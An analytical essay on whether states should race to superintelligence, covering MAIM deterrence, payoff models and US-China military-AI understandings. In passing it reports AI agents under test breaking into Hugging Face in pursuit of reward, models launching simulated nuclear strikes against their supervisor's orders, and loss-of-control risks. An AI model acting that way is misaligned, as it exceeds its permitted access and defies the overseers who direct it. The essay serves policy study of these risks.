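Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring decisive economic and military power, and that the free world's survival depended on reaching it before China. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but begins by granting its supporters four assumptions: someone can build AGI soon, sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who has that control, and a rival is already racing or soon will be.

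The assumption about a decisive advantage is the hardest to defend, because it combines several steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research, so progress becomes much faster.
2. The leader's head start grows into a large gap in ability, which rivals can't close by copying, theft or sabotage.
3. The leader turns better AI into military power that even nuclear-armed rivals can't resist.
4. The leader stays in control of its own systems throughout.

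In the first step, AI systems design their successors without human help, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls an "intelligence recursion". This might make even a short lead matter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a leader that starts three months before its rival would make what used to be two and a half years of progress before the rival begins. The rival would then speed up too, but it would stay that far behind unless it found another way to catch up.

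### How long a lead might last

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States. Scharre's 2026 estimate was only a few months. The gap may not have shrunk, since the two estimates may have measured it differently, but neither suggests that the United States is pulling away. If tighter controls stretched the lead to 18 months, as Scharre thought they might, and progress ran at ten times its normal speed, that lead would equal 15 years of progress at the normal speed.

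Followers have cheap ways to catch up, such as training their own models on the leader's outputs or stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security, on which only the top level would stop a determined and well-funded state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A thief would still need enough computing power to run the stolen model at scale, and China has less of it. Estimates of the gap compare models that outsiders can test. The real lead could be longer if a company keeps a stronger model for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

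### From better AI to dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect superintelligence to produce "superweapons" such as advanced missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they think the larger advantage would be in making and fielding each breakthrough before anyone else. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that scientists must still validate discoveries and factories must still make things, which will probably take years. The Pentagon's late deliveries of small drones support him so far, because the delays came from missing parts, which a cleverer design would not have supplied.

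Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to dominance. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they suggest that people guessing at the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it applies equally to predictions that superintelligence would bring dominance.

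To gain a decisive advantage, the leader must also keep control of its AI, however far ahead it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Those agents were far from superintelligent, and recursive self-improvement would give much more capable systems greater freedom to act.

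### Threatening to disable the leader's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt (who used to run Google) and Wang (who founded the data company Scale AI) accept much of the argument for dominance but conclude that other states would not allow any state to achieve it. They compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Rivals would be at the leader's mercy if it kept control of the superintelligence, and in danger along with everyone else if it lost control, so they would have reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

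Rivals could begin by spying on the leader and secretly sabotaging its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its data centres openly, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Since every leading state can expect this, none should dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

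Hendrycks and Khoja think this standoff is the default, and they want to make it safer. They say states should tell each other which projects they would attack, escalate one step at a time, put data centres far from cities, and eventually let others check what the computers inside are doing. They hope this will hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

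### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

A state with a second-strike capability can wait to act until another state attacks it. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before its rival had superintelligence, because afterwards might be too late.

| | Nuclear deterrence | AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Satellites and radar can usually detect a missile attack | Data centres are easy to see, but new algorithms are not |
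| **Threshold** | A nuclear attack is a distinct event | AI improves in small steps |
| **Reliability** | Enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Sabotage might fail or only cause a delay |
| **Escalation** | Each side can wait for the other to attack | Each side may feel it has to act early |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and consider four missing for AI and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful, because MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating for an attack, and sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. In September 2025 they instead compared MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The 2026 war did not settle the matter of that programme, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. Sabotaging American or Chinese data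 centres would be much more dangerous, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

### Objections and replies

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips and data centres may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American rivals. A state may start a needless war because it mistakes a large cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence, or lose everything because it misses a real bid. Spying on a project also makes it easier to copy. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, said theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage.

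Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that only watches its rival can survive a false alarm more easily than one that has promised to attack.

Setting the threshold for an attack is a harder problem, because a leader could make each step too small to justify one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as a line that no state should cross. Some critics think a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Crossing the line has probably become harder to detect since 2025, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies. A company could go from automating nearly all of its research to automating all of it without any change visible to satellites.

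Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying what would qualify, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But attacking a power grid is a hostile act, whereas companies train better models as a normal part of their business. Until governments see some kinds of training as a threat, a vague warning about such training will be easy to ignore.

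As for reliability, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions, are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and depend on fragile chip supplies. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The victim might also rebuild, or spread its training over many smaller sites.

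Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in an earlier essay that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state. The state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it may decide to try anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences. Their answer makes MAIM look more like a way to slow a race than a way to prevent one.

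Finally, sabotage could lead to war. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack, so even the lower steps would hardly be safe for China. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself, since a state that expected to be dominated might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are partly right, but a declared policy of sabotage would give both sides a standing reason to prepare attacks and to look for signs that the other was close.

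Delaney has tried to quantify the argument, taking China as the state that threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's guesses, and the result would fall to 15 percent if each were ten points lower or rise to 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

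### Exposed or protected data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and wants each country to hide, disperse and protect its own so that neither has to rely much on the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

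This disagreement is largely about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually or suddenly. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of lasting dominance. If he is right, there will be little reason to bomb a data centre, and protecting AI projects will make everyone calmer. If progress accelerates suddenly, a well-protected project may be impossible to stop.

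Protecting data centres also creates a security dilemma. If a government buried its data centres, its rival would struggle to tell whether it was trying to survive an attack or preparing a secret sprint to superintelligence.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a selfish state. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change two of the payoffs. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

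| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | After the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

A decisive advantage may be out of reach, which lowers the value of racing alone. A mutual race also loses value because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. AI could escape human control, people could use obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could also bring down other systems, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they no longer run their own affairs. Making AI obedient solves only the first of these problems. The others require laws, agreements and institutions, which take time to build.

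Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument has some merit. But if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, and a test is of little use to a developer who would lose the race by stopping.

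In the revised table, a state no longer gains anything by racing alone, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On these payoffs, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does better to race.

The case against racing therefore depends on how the rival responds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state makes its rival much less likely to race by holding back. Suppose the rival had a 30 percent chance of holding back if the state raced and a 60 percent chance if it didn't. Racing would then be worth 1.6 on average and holding back 1.8. If the 60 percent chance were only 50 percent, holding back would be worth 1.5, and racing would be better. Nobody knows how strongly Beijing or Washington would respond to the other's restraint, and this matters more to the argument than the exact payoffs.

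Restraint would also be better if a mutual race were worse than defeat, for example because it might end in human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it aside.

### The triple risk and the forecasts behind it

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described three dangers for a country that starts a race. It could lose, it could provoke a war, or both sides could lose control of AI.

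They doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and although President Trump talks of winning, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Americans could therefore start a race by mistakenly believing that one had already begun. This evidence is not conclusive, because a secret Chinese project would leave few public traces, and the brief American ban in June on foreign use of Anthropic's best models suggests that controls may be tightening.

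Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether the race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a computer program that seems harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and leaders might take that risk again if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces many of the world's advanced chips.

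Rendall and colleagues' evidence on loss of control includes a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40 percent thought that power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. The 2,778 participants also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The survey is now three years old, and they note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. There is less agreement on whether such an AI would turn against human interests, or whether people would notice in time.

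Both sides in this debate rely on the forecast that AI progress will be rapid and self-reinforcing. Such progress would make a decisive advantage more plausible, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack and engineers less time to keep the AI under control. Slow progress would reduce both the risks of racing and the advantage to be gained. A supporter of racing therefore has to believe that AI will advance fast enough to bring dominance but not so fast that its makers lose control, and that rivals will not stop the leader in time.

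### If the rival races anyway

A state that holds back may lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what it should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But restraint looks reckless even to a government that thinks a rival will only probably race, if it also thinks the winner will rule the others. A rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI, which would harm the state that held back too.

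Another reason to race, according to Aschenbrenner, is that a leader with a healthy margin can use part of it to work on safety, and can then press others to accept common rules. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution, which gives this argument some support. But a three-month pause would use up a three-month lead. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence, or that the Trump administration would use its lead for safety. Hegseth's order on AI dominance gives them good reason to doubt the administration.

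A state that fears losing has options between an all-out race and giving up. It can stay close enough to the leader to follow, protect itself against AI-enabled attacks, and negotiate limits it can verify. Mazarr, who opposes both racing and sabotage, still wants the United States to invest enough not to fall decisively behind. RAND argued in July 2026 that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI might pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding the accidents and disruptions it causes. They could do so only if the winner's advantage were not decisive.

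## What China and the United States have agreed about military AI

China and the United States have reached three understandings since 2024 that bear on AI in war. Two are in writing and commit the countries to very little. The third would restrict how their armed forces use AI, but it is known mainly from an American official's television interview.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the White House put it. China's government made the same point in its own summary, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The two leaders also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they didn't name anything this would rule out.

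The statement was progress, because American officials had been pressing China for months to talk about nuclear arms at all, and the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, had apparently not covered nuclear decisions. It was also an easy promise to make because, as far as outsiders know, neither government planned to let software launch nuclear weapons.

### The Washington summit, September 2026

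On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump had already ruled out negotiating limits on AI development. He wrote online that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. Xi called for AI to stay under human control in his remarks at the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

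The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words as the Chinese list.

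The two governments did not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had settled on "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese list refers to AI throughout. The difference would matter in a treaty. Trump uses his term for AI in general, but a lawyer could easily argue that a program steering a $3,000 drone is not super intelligence and so is not covered by the treaty's rules.

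Nearly two months after the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much each government cared about it.

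Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help both countries, since each may suffer if the other releases a dangerous model.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

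Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three descriptions of the rule that he gave in that interview, which would have very different effects.

| Bessent's description | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
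|---|---|---|
| People are always involved in any military decision that AI makes | A missile defence that fires by itself | Software that recommends targets to an officer |
| AI is not autonomous in major military actions | AI running an air campaign alone | Autonomous drones in a small raid |
| No major operation starts without a person involved | AI starting a war | AI picking every target in a war that people started |

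He almost certainly did not mean the broadest version literally, because warships of both countries carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without human approval. The narrowest version would affect almost nothing that either military is known to be planning.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". His statement is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't mention military action, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view, not as something the two men agreed on. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

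No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major.

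That same day, after the leaders held a further meeting with Vladimir Putin, all three governments published similar versions of a joint declaration on other subjects, as Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration also covered fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the immunity of officials from international courts, but not AI. Trump and Xi may have seen AI as a matter for the two of them, or they may not have agreed on enough to write down. They may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

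Even a written version might change little without better definitions. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over autonomous weapons, and researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology want people to give the final order to fire, so both militaries could say they already comply. David Petraeus, the former CIA director, believes that a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. If he is right, that strike would have satisfied all three of Bessent's descriptions.

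Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also thinks researchers lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to tell which decisions a rule most needs to reserve for humans.

### Wider declarations on military AI

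Larger groups of countries have agreed to more in writing than China and the United States have on their own. At a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, backed a short call to action. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a longer "blueprint", which the United States endorsed and China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training, but the United States and China both declined. None of these documents is legally binding.

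The American refusal came less than a month after Hegseth's January order on AI dominance, and the new attitude probably made even voluntary principles unwelcome. American strength alone cannot explain the refusal, because the United States was just as eager to stay ahead in 2023, when it launched its own declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed that declaration, though not China or Russia. China stayed out in Seoul without any comparable order, so a state can also refuse when it is behind.

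Some governments and officials want a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that autonomous weapons are politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that includes only those nobody can stop once they have started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban using that definition would restrict China and other countries very little.

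### Is slowing down "unilateral disarmament"?

Hours before Xi landed in Washington in September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" and that the United States had to focus on maintaining its dominance in AI. MeriTalk reports that he was speaking during a debate about whether to slow AI development. Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed calls for a slowdown.

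Trump made a similar argument after the summit, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He thought the United States was at least a year ahead and saw no reason to share: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Stanley has a point about any slowdown that binds only Americans. If the United States stops for six months and China doesn't, the American lead shrinks by about six months and someone else still builds the dangerous systems. This is a fair objection to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on the day Stanley spoke, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. But Sanders also wants Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause, which would bind both countries.

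Bessent drew the same distinction after Shenzhen. He wanted American companies to stay ahead, but said a rule on military operations had nothing to do with competition if both sides accepted it. The administration therefore accepts, at least in principle, reciprocal limits on how armed forces use AI, but rejects limits on how fast companies improve it. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

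A better defence of Stanley's position is that a mutual limit becomes unilateral if the other side cheats and nobody notices. In the model of Aland and Beland, a state with a modest bonus for leading (d = 0.5) tests first only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to do the same. Suppose Aland puts that chance at 50 percent. If a promise from Beland raises it to 60 percent, Aland still won't test first, but it will if inspections raise the chance to 75 percent. If "whoever wins SI wins", as Trump said on 20 November, the bonus for leading is too large for any amount of inspection to be enough.

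Trump's estimate of the lead seems inconsistent with his refusal to slow down. If the United States is a year ahead, it could pause for three months on its own and still be nine months ahead. If Scharre is right that Chinese models trail by only a few months, slowing down alone would be riskier, but then Trump could not cite a comfortable lead as his reason for refusing to cooperate.

### Why leaders and laggards both distrust limits

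Suppose one country, Aland, has military AI that scores 100 on some scale, and another, Beland, has military AI that scores 80. If they freeze their programmes, Beland stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they instead agree on a common ceiling of 100, Aland must stop while Beland catches up. Each limit looks unfair to one country, even if it would make both safer.

Rules on how forces use AI cause less trouble, but they can still affect one side more than the other. Suppose Aland's software takes one minute to plan a strike and Beland's takes five. If a new rule adds two minutes for a person to check each plan, the times become three and seven minutes. Aland is still four minutes ahead, but it has gone from five times as fast as Beland to just over twice as fast. A government that paid for speed may feel that it has lost most of its advantage.

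China has long rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes. It also has reason to be suspicious of American proposals on AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Chinese officials could see American talk of AI safety as another way to keep China behind, much as Trump sees Xi's calls for control as an attempt to hold America back.

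The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to the idea that leaders accept limits only after losing their lead. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recount that the United States tried to lock in its nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s, and that the major treaties came after the Soviet Union had largely closed the gap. Yet Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, and the hotline, at first a teleprinter link, did not require the stronger side to give anything up.

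### Why software is hard to verify

The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles required inspectors to distinguish the SS-20, which it prohibited, from the SS-25, which it allowed. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads. Experts therefore built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Anyone with the right training could repeat the measurement and get the same answer.

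Nothing comparable exists for AI. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may have identical hardware. An inspector could watch an operator press the approval button, and an engineer could remove that step an hour later with a software update. Letting the inspector examine the software would help only a little, because researchers who study neural networks cannot yet prove what a model will do. A military that opened its targeting software to a rival would also be showing the rival how to fool it.

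Fujimoto and Benz add three difficulties, drawn from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure. It changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The talks that led to the ABM Treaty lasted about two and a half years. If companies release a new model every three months, a treaty that took as long to negotiate would be ten models out of date when the leaders signed it.

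The contrast with nuclear weapons is slightly overstated, because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can count. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction rely on the same fact. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to check than a limit on use. But it would restrict what Trump refuses to restrict, and it would not cover a small program that picks targets on board a drone.

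Domestic law could provide another partial check. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as American forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither. If the bills became law, courts, auditors and journalists could expose violations, and China could follow their findings. The United States would have no similar way to monitor the PLA, so the laws would reassure Beijing much more than Washington.

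### Measures that need little checking

Cold War governments also used confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI, but that confidence-building measures could start now. These measures require little trust because neither side gives up anything that the other could exploit by cheating.

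Each side can check that a hotline works by using it, so neither needs to inspect it, but the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces would be useful mainly if it made officers answer during a dispute, when their leaders may want to show displeasure by staying silent.

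Incident notices could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might well think the American government had attacked it. A prompt message explaining that the agents had escaped from a company's test, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check against their own records, would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait before responding. But a government could also attack on purpose and use a notice to blame a malfunction. Governments will also be tempted to hide embarrassing failures. It matters that the two sides have not published a threshold for reporting incidents, because a vague one would make failures easier to hide.

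The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is harder to verify, but both governments have a strong interest in keeping it. A state that let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons would risk its own destruction if the software made a mistake. Experiments with language models give both governments a further reason. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, researchers in 2024 had five models play the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Those models are now well out of date, and a simulation is not a war, but it would be dangerous to find out in a real crisis whether their successors behave better.

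Fear of a disarming strike could still lead a government to want a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter. Russia took no part in the 2024 statement.

Keeping the final decision under human control also leaves much of the process before it open to AI. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its command systems included linking nuclear command to a network in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information. A president could make the decision personally but base it on a false warning produced by a program. The United States and China could extend their promise by agreeing that people will check any warning of an attack against a second, independent kind of sensor before leaders act on it. Neither country could verify that the other was making these checks, but each would have good reason to make them anyway.
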